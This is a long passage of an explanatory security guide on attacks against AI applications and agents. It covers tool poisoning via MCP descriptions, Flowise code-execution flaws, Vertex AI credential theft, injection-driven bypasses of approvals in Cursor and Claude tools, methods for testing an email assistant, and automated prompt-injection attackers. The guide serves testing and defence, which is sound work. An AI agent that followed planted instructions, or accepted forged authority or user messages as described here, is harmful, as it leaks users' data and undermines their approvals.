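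OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after Zenity reported it. It removed the part of the link that held the instruction and detected no abuse, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. According to Zenity, a second cause was that instructions in ordinary prose could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. Changing the link does not solve that problem. An attacker might find another way to get text to the builder, and approvals would then protect the user only if the conversation could not change them.

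### Connectors and the text they bring

Many applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and runs either on the user's computer or on someone else's. The server sends the application each tool's name, its description and the values it expects, and the application adds these to the model's input.

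In tool poisoning, a tool's description includes instructions to the model. Suppose the company adds a currency converter to its email assistant, and the converter's description contains an instruction to include the latest email with every request for an exchange rate. When the employee asks for a rate, she gets the right answer, and the converter's operator receives a copy of her email. The converter doesn't have to run to cause harm, because its description is in the model's input from the start and could change how the model uses the mail tool.

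Malicious instructions in a connector's tool description are an indirect prompt injection, but the weakness is in how the application handles connectors. The application places a third party's text alongside the developer's own tool descriptions in every conversation, whereas a planted email has to be retrieved first. Users often see only a tool's name, so showing them the full description before they approve the tool would help, though few would read a long one.

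A malicious server can do harm even without a poisoned description, because it receives whatever the model sends in a tool call and can keep a copy or return false results. A server that was harmless when the company approved it may change later, for example if someone steals its publisher's account. An application can save the approved description and ask for approval again if the text changes, but this won't detect new code behind the same description. A company can keep using a version it has checked if the server runs on its own machines, but otherwise it has to rely on the operator.

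Running a server locally creates another risk, because the application has to start a program on the machine. *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025), an entry in GitLab's security advisory database, describes this problem in Flowise, an open-source drag-and-drop tool for building AI applications. Flowise's Custom MCP feature runs operating-system commands by design, partly to start local servers. But a default installation had no login unless the operator set a username and password. A feature that might be acceptable for a trusted administrator was therefore potentially available to anyone who could reach the Flowise server.

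### Settings that ran as code in Flowise

The Custom MCP feature also had a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-59528. To connect Flowise to an MCP server, a user enters the connection settings as text. *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that version 3.0.5 passed this text to a JavaScript function that evaluates its input as code. Anyone who could submit settings could therefore submit code, which Flowise would run with full privileges.

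Flowise's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025), lists the consequences as full system compromise, file access, command execution and data theft. The attack does not involve the language model. The flaw resembles SQL injection and can be fixed just as completely, because a parser can read the settings as plain values without executing them.

The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. According to Flowise's advisory, an attacker can exploit it with only an API token (a key that lets a program use the server), but GitLab's entry scores it as requiring no privileges. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6 in September 2025.

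Operators run Flowise on their own servers, so each had to install the update. In April 2026, more than six months later, the security firm VulnCheck detected the first attempts to exploit the flaw, all from a single internet address. Xakep's *Критическая уязвимость Flowise активно применяется в атаках* (2026) reports that between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations were reachable from the internet at the time. That count doesn't separate vulnerable installations from updated ones, but some had probably not been updated, according to TechRadar's *Top open source AI platform Flowise hit by maximum-level security issue*. VulnCheck had already seen attackers use two other Flowise flaws.

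The problem extends beyond Flowise to Langflow. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by September 2026 hackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, a Langflow flaw that let an attacker run Python code on a server without logging in.

### Borrowed identities in Vertex AI

Code on a cloud server runs under an account, and that account's permissions limit what an intruder can reach. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI systems, uses accounts called service agents, which Google creates and manages so that its services can work with a customer's data. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security firm XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) showed two ways for someone with few permissions to take over a service agent.

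One flaw involved Ray on Vertex AI, a software library for spreading AI work across many machines that Google offers on its Vertex AI platform. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a Ray cluster's page in Google's console and find a link to a command line on the cluster's main machine. The link gave her root access, meaning full control of the machine. She could then request the service agent's access token from the machine's metadata service, which supplies programs with temporary credentials. The token let her read and write stored files, logs and BigQuery databases, but its scope was too limited for managing other accounts. Attackers have separately targeted Ray servers left open to the internet.

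The other way used Vertex AI Agent Engine, which runs customers' agents. An agent's tools can contain any Python code, so a user with permission to update the agent could add malicious code to a tool. Shparaga and Hasson hid theirs in a currency converter. When someone next used the converter, the code gave the two researchers control of the machine, and they obtained the service agent's token from the machine's metadata service. With that token, an attacker could read every chat session, the agents' saved memories and the project's stored files. The attacker needed no storage permissions in the project, because the update could come from a public storage area in any account.

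Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", although it forwarded the report to its product team. Its position is more reasonable for Agent Engine, because a person who is allowed to replace an agent's code should expect to be able to run code. Even there, the code could read far more than the person who supplied it could. Google's position is harder to defend for Ray, where a role meant only for viewing gave its holder control of a machine and the ability to change data. Neither attack required manipulating a model. In Agent Engine, the model only called a tool that the attacker had already altered.

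XM Cyber advised customers to restrict the permissions involved. *Double Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, later examined the same default service agent in Agent Engine. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that extracted the service agent's credentials. With these, they could read all the stored files in the customer's project and download restricted Google software that Agent Engine runs on.

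Google responded by documenting more clearly how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. This is effective, but it protects only customers who make the change. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that the service agent cannot alter the production software that other customers rely on, so an intruder in one customer's project cannot spread to others that way.

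### Files and add-ons that carry code

Unit 42 also found that Agent Engine stored the agent's code in a pickle file. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the objects, and these steps can include function calls, so a malicious file can run commands as soon as a program loads it. Unit 42 warns that an attacker who altered the agent's file might gain lasting control of the agent's environment, but it did not test this.

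The same risk applies to models that people download. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but developers have often shared models in formats based on pickle. Loading such a file may run its author's code before the model produces any output. The model may then work normally, so testing its answers would not reveal the problem. A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the numbers and their labels but no code. If a pickle file is unavoidable, the user can open it in an isolated environment, as Unit 42 did.

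Add-ons for agents carry a similar risk, because the user installs someone else's code or instructions in a program that can already reach her files. The Hacker News reported a demonstration in January 2026 that used a malicious plugin uploaded to a marketplace for Claude Code. The plugin bypassed the human approval requirement by using hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. An indirect prompt injection then made the agent send out the user's files.

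The plugin demonstrated that the method works, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost data to it. Unit 42 says that attackers already disguise malware as helpful ready-made agents, but names no example. Developers can take the same precautions as with other software packages, such as checking who publishes an add-on and reviewing updates before installing them. Reviewers also need to read any prose the add-on gives the model, because a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss an injection.

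### When a bug and an injection combine

The plugin attack combined a software mechanism with a prompt injection. A prompt injection can only change what the model writes or which tools it calls. An outsider may be unable to reach a bug deeper in the application unless something inside the application passes hostile input to it. A prompt injection can make the model pass that input, and the bug then lets the attacker do more than the injection alone would allow.

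A later flaw in Flowise, CVE-2026-70477, lay in how the software handled code written by a model. Flowise's CSV Agent, which works with spreadsheet data, has a model write Python code and then runs it. An attacker could inject text that made the model write malicious code, and that code could get past Flowise's blocklist of forbidden elements. It then ran on the server without a proper sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the machine. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and version 3.1.3 fixes it, according to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026).

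The attacker had to submit a program directly in the Custom MCP flaw, but here could submit prose and have the model write the program. A model that resists injections better would make the attack less likely to work, and a sandbox would limit the damage when it succeeded. The blocklist was a weak substitute for a sandbox because its developers had to anticipate every dangerous way of writing the code.

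Cursor, an AI code editor, had a flaw (CVE-2026-22708, according to The Hacker News) that undermined the user's approval of commands. Cursor ran some simple commands without approval because it treated them as harmless. An indirect prompt injection could make the agent use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. If the user later approved a routine command, the altered settings would make it run the attacker's code. The approval request would show the command accurately but would not show that its effect had changed. Planted text can reach coding agents in many ways, including through pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose to a project.

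A software bug can also let an attacker inject prompts. In a flaw called ShadowPrompt, Claude's browser extension accepted prompts from subdomains of claude.ai as well as the main site. One subdomain hosted software from another company, Arkose Labs, that had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an outsider run a script on someone else's page. Any website could use such a script to send prompts to the extension. The security firm Koi confirmed on 18 January 2026 that a new version of the extension accepted prompts only from claude.ai itself. Anthropic later reopened the report of the flaw because people with older versions were still at risk, and Arkose Labs fixed its software on 19 February.

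An attack on Claude Dispatch began in a similar way, but the attacker also had to persuade the model. Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could send instructions through Dispatch as if they came from the user. In the demonstration, Claude was at first reluctant to install an unfamiliar software package. It installed the package after the researchers sent a reassuring message in the user's name and had a script click the approval buttons. The package only opened the calculator, but it could have run other code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account.

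The model's caution was one of the last protections left in this attack, and it failed because the reassurance appeared to come from the user. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and decided to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October 2026. Weizman argues that other Claude features share the weakness because they also let a web session direct an agent on the user's computer. One remedy would be to require approval in a desktop window outside the browser, where an extension could not click the button.

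## How does a researcher test an AI application, step by step?

Suppose the company with the email assistant hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could use the assistant to steal from the staff. An attack could exploit the model, the surrounding software or both, so the tester has to examine the whole product. OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out eight steps, starting with objectives and scope and ending with a retest after the repairs.

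### Permission and scope

The tester needs written permission before sending the first email, because testing without it could be a criminal offence. The company can permit attacks only on its own accounts and its own installation of the assistant, not on the model's supplier or the supplier's other customers, so the tester also has to follow the supplier's rules for security research.

The agreement names the accounts and tools that the tester may attack, the dates of the test, and someone who can switch off the assistant if an attack goes wrong. It should also require the tester to stop and tell the company as soon as any real employee's data appears.

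A good objective is to find out whether someone who can only send email to an employee can obtain a file from her private folder. The test succeeds if even one such file reaches the tester's server, and a rude or nonsensical answer from the assistant doesn't count. "Find out whether the assistant is safe" would be a poor objective because nobody could say when the tester had met it.

### Ways in, ways out and the routes between them

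The tester first lists every piece of text in the model's input that an outsider can write. In an email, this includes the subject line, the sender's display name and any attachments, as well as the body. The security firm SecureLayer7 also lists file names, calendar invites, notes on contact cards and words inside images, which software may convert to text for the model. The list also includes text that may not reach the model for months, such as a supplier's document that sits in a shared folder until a search retrieves it.

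The tester then lists everything the assistant can do and every way data can leave it. The list includes the tool for sending mail, the display of an answer (as in EchoLeak), and any connector. It also includes saving a note to memory, which sends nothing out but can affect later sessions.

A route connects an outsider's text to one of these actions through a request that an employee might plausibly make. Four examples for the email assistant are:

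| Outsider's text | Request that brings it in | Action to test |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | "Find my flight number" | Sending a message to an outside address |
| Description in a meeting invitation | "What do I have on Thursday?" | Displaying an image from an outside server |
| Supplier's document in a shared folder | "Summarise our delivery terms" | Saving a note to memory |
| Result from a currency converter | "What is this invoice in euros?" | Calling the converter again with private text |

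An application that reads eight kinds of outside text and can take five actions has 40 routes from text to action, and the tester can try many wordings on each. The tester can rule out some routes by reading the settings, and should test the rest in order of the harm they would do. The report should list any untested routes, because OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings.

### The OWASP checklists

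A tester who works only from these lists may overlook a whole class of attack, so most also consult a published catalogue. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks fourth and data or model poisoning fifth. The rest, in order, are unbounded consumption (use of the model without adequate limits), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

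OWASP bases its ranking mainly on a vote by practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also compared the vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to a ReversingLabs interview with the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but it could also be that attackers seldom try it or that victims seldom notice.

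An industry-wide ranking is a poor guide to the order in which to test one product. Improper output handling ranks last, yet in EchoLeak the stolen data left through the display of Copilot's answers. The tester can use the routes to decide what to try first and the list to check for omissions.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents, which suits the email assistant better. The right-hand column below gives a check on the assistant for each entry.

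| Entry in the agentic list | A check on the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Does a planted email change what the assistant is trying to do? |
| Tool misuse | Can outside text make it delete mail or send it in bulk? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Can it open folders that the employee herself cannot? |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Can a connector change its tool description without new approval? |
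| Unexpected code execution | Does anything in an attachment run as a program? |
| Memory and context poisoning | Does text from an email survive in the assistant's saved notes? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Does it check who sent a request that claims to come from another agent? |
| Cascading failures | Does one false record pass through several automatic steps unchecked? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Does the approval screen show the real recipient, or only the assistant's explanation? |
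| Rogue agents | Does it take or conceal actions that nobody requested, even without an attacker? |

The categories overlap, so two testers who find the same flaw could report different numbers of problems. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack, but it would also fit three entries in the list for LLM applications: prompt injection, information disclosure and output handling.

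Neither list gives test instructions. OWASP (2025) published the first version of its *AI Testing Guide* that November to provide repeatable test cases. Of the guide's 32 tests, 14 are for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate tests. Some of the others, such as those for bias and explainability, concern whether people can trust the system more generally, and a tester with a week to examine the email assistant could reasonably leave them out.

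### The bare model, the test copy and the live product

The easiest way to try an attack is on the model alone. The tester pastes a planted email into the model's input, adds a question from the employee and reads the reply. A program can repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon, so it is a good way to compare wordings. But the bare model has no mailbox search, link filter or permissions, so testing it alone can make a product look more or less secure than it is. In the case of EchoLeak, such a test could have shown that the model would write a link containing private data, but not that Copilot stripped ordinary links from its answers or that a Teams service offered a way around the browser's restrictions.

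A test copy of the whole product avoids most of this. OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the product's own interface so that its filters apply. In *From Guardrails to Proof*, written for the security company HackerOne, Singh and Bozdemir similarly argue that checking whether a prompt looks suspicious does not establish what an attacker could do with the deployed system. HackerOne has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tests of deployed systems, but EchoLeak supports it.

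Even a careful copy differs from the live product. A test mailbox might hold 30 emails, so a search will retrieve the planted email far more often than it would from an employee's 40,000. The live product may also have an old setting that nobody copied, like the expired domain on Salesforce's list of permitted sites.

The live product has the real settings, and a test there also shows whether the company's security staff notice the attack. Running hundreds of trials there is risky, because a mistake could expose real people's data and the supplier may block the tester's account. A failed attack is also hard to interpret if the tester can't see whether the search missed the email, a filter removed it or the model ignored it. It makes sense to choose wordings on the bare model first, then measure success rates on the test copy, and finally confirm the worst findings with a few runs on the live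 product, using accounts created for the test.

### Checking each part before the whole

An attack on the email assistant can fail at several points, so the tester checks each one separately on the test copy. OWASP recommends first confirming that each protection works in normal use. If the approval screen never appears, even for an ordinary message, the tester can't learn anything about an attack from the screen's absence.

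The tester checks permissions by bypassing the model and sending tool calls directly to the software that executes them. One call might request a folder that the employee is not allowed to open. If the software returns the folder, it has a permissions flaw that training the model will not fix. A rule that exists only in the system prompt will not block these calls, because the software does not use the system prompt.

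The tester checks the search in a similar way, querying it under different employees' logins and looking for passages that each employee should not see. OWASP treats any such passage as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, since the search has already released it. The tester also plants a document in the system by the route an attacker would use, such as an email or a shared upload. Testing whether the model follows the document's instructions makes sense only after the tester confirms that a realistic question retrieves it.

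According to OWASP, a model that resists an attack in a single message may still be manipulated over a long conversation, so testers should measure the two separately. Human reviewers can also become less careful over time, and an employee who has approved 20 harmless messages may approve the twenty-first without reading it. OWASP suggests testing whether such fatigue, or apparent urgency, leads reviewers to approve a harmful action.

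### Proving harm without causing it

The tester now has to show that an outsider could steal a file, without exposing a real one. The company creates a dummy employee with a mailbox and a private folder, and a dummy colleague for her to write to. The tester puts an invented merger plan in the folder. The plan contains a marker, a random string of characters that appears nowhere else. The tester also sets up an outside mailbox and a web server, and logs everything that reaches them.

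The tester emails the dummy employee from the outside mailbox, then logs in as her and asks the assistant an ordinary question. If the marker appears in the server's log, private text has left the company, and the tester can establish this without interpreting the assistant's answer. If the tester puts a different marker in each file and changes the markers for every run, the log also shows which file leaked and when.

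The tester should place the marker in a realistic document. If the planted email asks for the most sensitive information available, the model may pass over a file of random characters, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attack does not work. Running the same question with a harmless email in place of the planted one is also a useful check. If the marker still reaches the server, something other than the injection caused the leak.

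The same approach works for harm other than theft. The tester can have the assistant delete a dummy message or request a payment to an account the company controls. If the flaw lets an attacker run code, opening the calculator is enough to demonstrate it, as in the attack on Claude Dispatch.

Once the marker arrives, the tester has shown that the attack works and has no reason to explore further with the same access. Deleting the original email may not be enough to clean up, because a planted document can remain in the search index, or an instruction in the assistant's memory. The tester has to remove these too, or a real employee might set off the attack a month later.

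### Why one run proves little

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same planted email may succeed in one run and fail in the next. One success proves that the attack is possible but gives little information about how often it works, and one failure gives even less.

Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds in a single run. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The only alternative is that at least one succeeds, so

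chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. A tester who tries it ten times has a chance of only 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of seeing it work at all. For a 95% chance of seeing it once, the tester needs 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

so the tester needs 59 runs. An attack that works 1% of the time needs 299.

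Testing the parts separately reduces the number of runs needed. If a typical question retrieves the planted email half the time, the model follows its instructions in 20% of those cases, and the data gets past the filters in half of those, the overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the tester uses only questions known to retrieve the email, the rate rises to 10% and 29 runs are enough. The company can also use the separate rates to see where a repair would help most.

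The formula only holds if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. If the assistant remembers earlier sessions, the first attempt may affect the second, so the tester should reset its memory each time. If the developer has set the model to always choose the most likely next word, the tester may learn little more from 59 identical runs than from one. An attack might also work every time for one employee question in twenty and never for the rest. A tester who repeated a single question 59 times would probably miss it, so the tester should vary the question as well as repeat it.

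A low rate is not necessarily reassuring. OWASP warns against dismissing rare outcomes with severe effects merely because a test seldom produced them.

### What scanners do, and where their judges err

Open-source scanners can automate part of the work of running and marking thousands of attempts. *garak* (2024) describes a scanner of the same name that is meant to be usable by security staff with no background in machine learning. It has four kinds of component: generators connect to the model under test, probes supply the attacks, buffs alter them, and detectors evaluate the replies. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) counted more than 20 specific pairs of attack and evaluation in garak, and found that its reports include every attack prompt, the model's response and the verdict.

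PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is a more flexible framework that a tester adapts to each job. It uses one language model to write attacks and another to evaluate the results, and the tester can edit the instructions given to both. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the company's shift from fully manual testing to testing with automated support, and notes that many runs help to estimate how likely a failure is.

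A scanner connected directly to a model tests only the model. To test the email assistant, the tester has to make the scanner send its attacks as emails, so that they pass through the mailbox search and the filters. OWASP notes that this may require a special testing interface.

The automatic judges also need checking. Garak's detectors look for certain words or phrases or use additional models, according to *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025). A detector that searches for a forbidden phrase may count a refusal as a successful attack because it quotes the phrase, and may miss a reply that gives the same information in other words. One of OWASP's examples asks a chatbot for someone's phone number and treats any series of digits in the reply as a leak. That rule would flag an invented number or the help desk's number, and would miss a real one spelled out in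 words.

A model used as a judge can assess meaning better than a word search can, but it also makes mistakes. If the assistant says it has forwarded the file, the judge may record a theft even though the assistant never issued the tool call. The judge may also miss a real theft if the assistant sends the file and then gives an ordinary answer. Because the judge reads text that contains an attack, it may also follow the attack's instructions.

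Even a small error rate in the judge matters when real successes are rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that the judge correctly flags nine of them but also flags 5% of the failures. It will flag nearly 60 attempts as successes, only nine of them real, and the apparent success rate will be about 6% instead of 1%. The tester should therefore rely on the server's log and the record of tool calls wherever possible, and read a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, including some of the reported failures.

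### What goes in the report

The company's developers have to be able to repeat the attack, so the tester records the exact versions of the model and the application, the date, the system prompt, the available tools and their permissions, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Without these details, if the attack later fails, nobody can tell whether someone has fixed the vulnerability or the supplier has only changed the model.

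The transcript should contain the whole input, including the retrieved passages, and every tool call with its values. The conversation on the employee's screen is not enough, because it may show an ordinary answer about a flight even though the application sent the stolen text out in an image address. The evidence should also include logs from the tester's server, which show whether the text arrived.

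OWASP asks for the rate at which an attack succeeded, not just a pass or fail. The tester should therefore report that the marker reached the server in, for example, three of 60 runs, and list the questions used. Three in 60 is 5%, but with so few successes the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The tester should also include the failed attempts, since a report with only the three successful transcripts would make the attack look far more reliable than it is.

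The same arithmetic applies when the company asks the tester to check a repair. If the attack worked 5% of the time before, ten failed attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, because there was a 60% chance of getting them even if it did nothing.

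## How well can software do the attacking?

The tester of the email assistant would need 2,360 runs to try each of the 40 routes 59 times, with only one wording per route. A scanner can do that many runs using attacks that someone wrote in advance. An automated attacker writes its own attacks and changes them when they fail.

### Propose, run, score, revise

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates agents doing banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. A user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The attacker controls one line on the article's web page and wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

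A language model called the generator proposes a line. The software puts it on the page and runs the agent, and a program checks whether the link went out. If it didn't, the same model, instructed to act as a judge, reads the record of the run and gives the reason, such as that the agent treated the line as data and ignored it. The generator then writes another version. In this case the seventh line worked before any revision was needed. It looked like an error message that offered the phishing link as a fallback.

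A success-or-failure score doesn't show the attacker which failed attempts came close. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, also measure how many of the necessary tool calls the agent made before it stopped. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest automatic rival. To use the method, the red team must know in advance which calls the attack needs.

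### Search, training and a written library

The simplest automated attackers prompt an ordinary language model to rewrite failed injections. PAIR repeatedly refines one attack, while TAP tries several branches and drops those that a judge scores poorly. Neither needs training, but both start from scratch in each new scenario. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 1% for PAIR and 8% for TAP against GPT-5-nano on the InjecAgent benchmark.

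Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. Two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use a method in which the model writes a group of injections for the same goal. Each injection scores *r* = 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The method compares each score with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ.

Training then makes injections with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight injections work, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the attacker learns nothing. This is a serious problem against a robust target. *PISmith* (2026) notes that RL-Hammer eases it by also training on easier targets. Wang and colleagues add that such attackers often need tens of thousands of queries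 to the target and may transfer poorly to a different one.

Wang and colleagues' system, PIMiner, stores what it learns in a library of text files. Each file describes one attack strategy, with a template, successful examples, the models and tasks it suits, and the conditions in which it fails. At first, the library contains only a blank form. For each scenario, a router picks the three most relevant files, and the attacker has up to ten attempts at the target. The attacker also receives notes on its earlier attempts in that scenario and in others from the same benchmark. After a batch of scenarios, another model adds the successful attacks to existing files or creates new ones, and records repeated failures.

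The researchers built the library on 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPI Arena, a set of 41 released from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The targets at this stage were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then tested PIMiner on new scenarios against nine models, including these five:

| Target | IPI Arena: share of 21 scenarios broken within ten attempts | AgentDojo: share of 30 scenarios broken within ten attempts |
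|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 was the only model in this table that was also a target while the library was growing, so the strategies carried over to several unfamiliar models. Opus 4.5 was a clear exception, with PIMiner breaking just one scenario in each set. The library also helped other attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, access to the library raised PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini on IPI Arena from 14% to 52%.

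Results on the older models may not apply to newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Damianakis and Psounis ran PIMiner against Claude Haiku 5.5 and broke five of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, only one more than the benchmark's own fixed attack. They used a mid-sized open model to write the attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, so a weaker attacker may explain part of the difference in results.

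### Counting different attacks

A success rate is the same whether one trick works in 400 scenarios or 30 tricks together cover the same 400. This matters because a real attacker needs only one technique that works. Let *R*ₖ be the share of scenarios in which an agent resists an attacker who uses only class *k* of techniques. The agent's worst-case robustness is the lowest *R*ₖ across all classes. A test that omits some classes takes the minimum of fewer values, so it can overstate worst-case robustness but never understate it.

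Damianakis and Psounis cite figures from Google for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating turns in the conversation. Evidently the general attacker had not made full use of that technique.

The attack program AutoPI works through a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which sorts injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. The attacker may present the injection as an instruction that overrides the user's, disguise its source, hide its meaning from filters (for example by switching language), give a reason to comply (such as a claim of authority), set up a fictional scene, or dictate the form of the answer. The six classes contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

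For each scenario, AutoPI's full sweep tries a fixed attack, then one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, and then up to three rewrites of each of those injections that fails. It stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts. Coverage is the share of techniques that succeed at least once anywhere in the benchmark. A labelling procedure assigns techniques from the text alone, so an attacker gets no credit for a technique it intended but didn't use.

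The comparison below used 949 AgentDojo scenarios with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are for each attacker using no more computing than AutoPI's full sweep. The technique counts come from longer runs of the rival attackers. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded, of 34 |
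|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections contained a claim of authority. The full sweep broke about half as many scenarios, but in more ways. An attack that makes few queries can still be expensive. PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, so under the equal-cost rule it got only 32 attempts per scenario, compared with AutoPI's 529.

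AutoPI has an advantage here because it searches with the same taxonomy used to measure its coverage. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in several ways, and AutoPI's lead shrank. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. They also compared the attack texts using two similarity measures that ignore the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's on one measure and more varied on the other. Against Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep broke six of 97 scenarios and its two trained rivals broke five each, a difference too small to rank them.

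### Why a larger haul can leave an agent weaker

Developers use successful attacks to train the next version of an agent, so a repetitive collection of attacks can affect that version's defences. Damianakis and Psounis did not train an agent on AutoPI's attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such an experiment with RL-Hammer and PISmith as the attackers.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. Under the most successful method, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's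 failed on 11.

The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of three further settings, which used another training method, another model or both, but these differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers had chosen ones on which simple attacks already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore shows that a larger collection can be worse, but not how often it is.

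He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on a few tricks. The formula for *A* gives an attacker no reason to look for a second trick while the first still works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of "the user's task is already finished" may learn to distrust that claim but remain vulnerable to a forged message from an administrator.

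To test this explanation, the researchers had a model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. A grader scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate family of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The team's own attacker, part of a system called PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It receives an additional reward of 1 − *E* for each successful attack, where *E* is the score for how well known strategies explain that attack, so a success scored at 0.9 adds only 0.1.

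Repetition explains why training on more attacks might add little protection, but not why it would weaken an agent. Copies of a common trick may crowd out rarer ones when the amount of training is fixed. The PIPETTE experiment compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either worse than before. Damianakis and Psounis cite more direct evidence from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Training an agent on additional generated attacks, which clustered around two templates, raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

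### OpenAI's attacker

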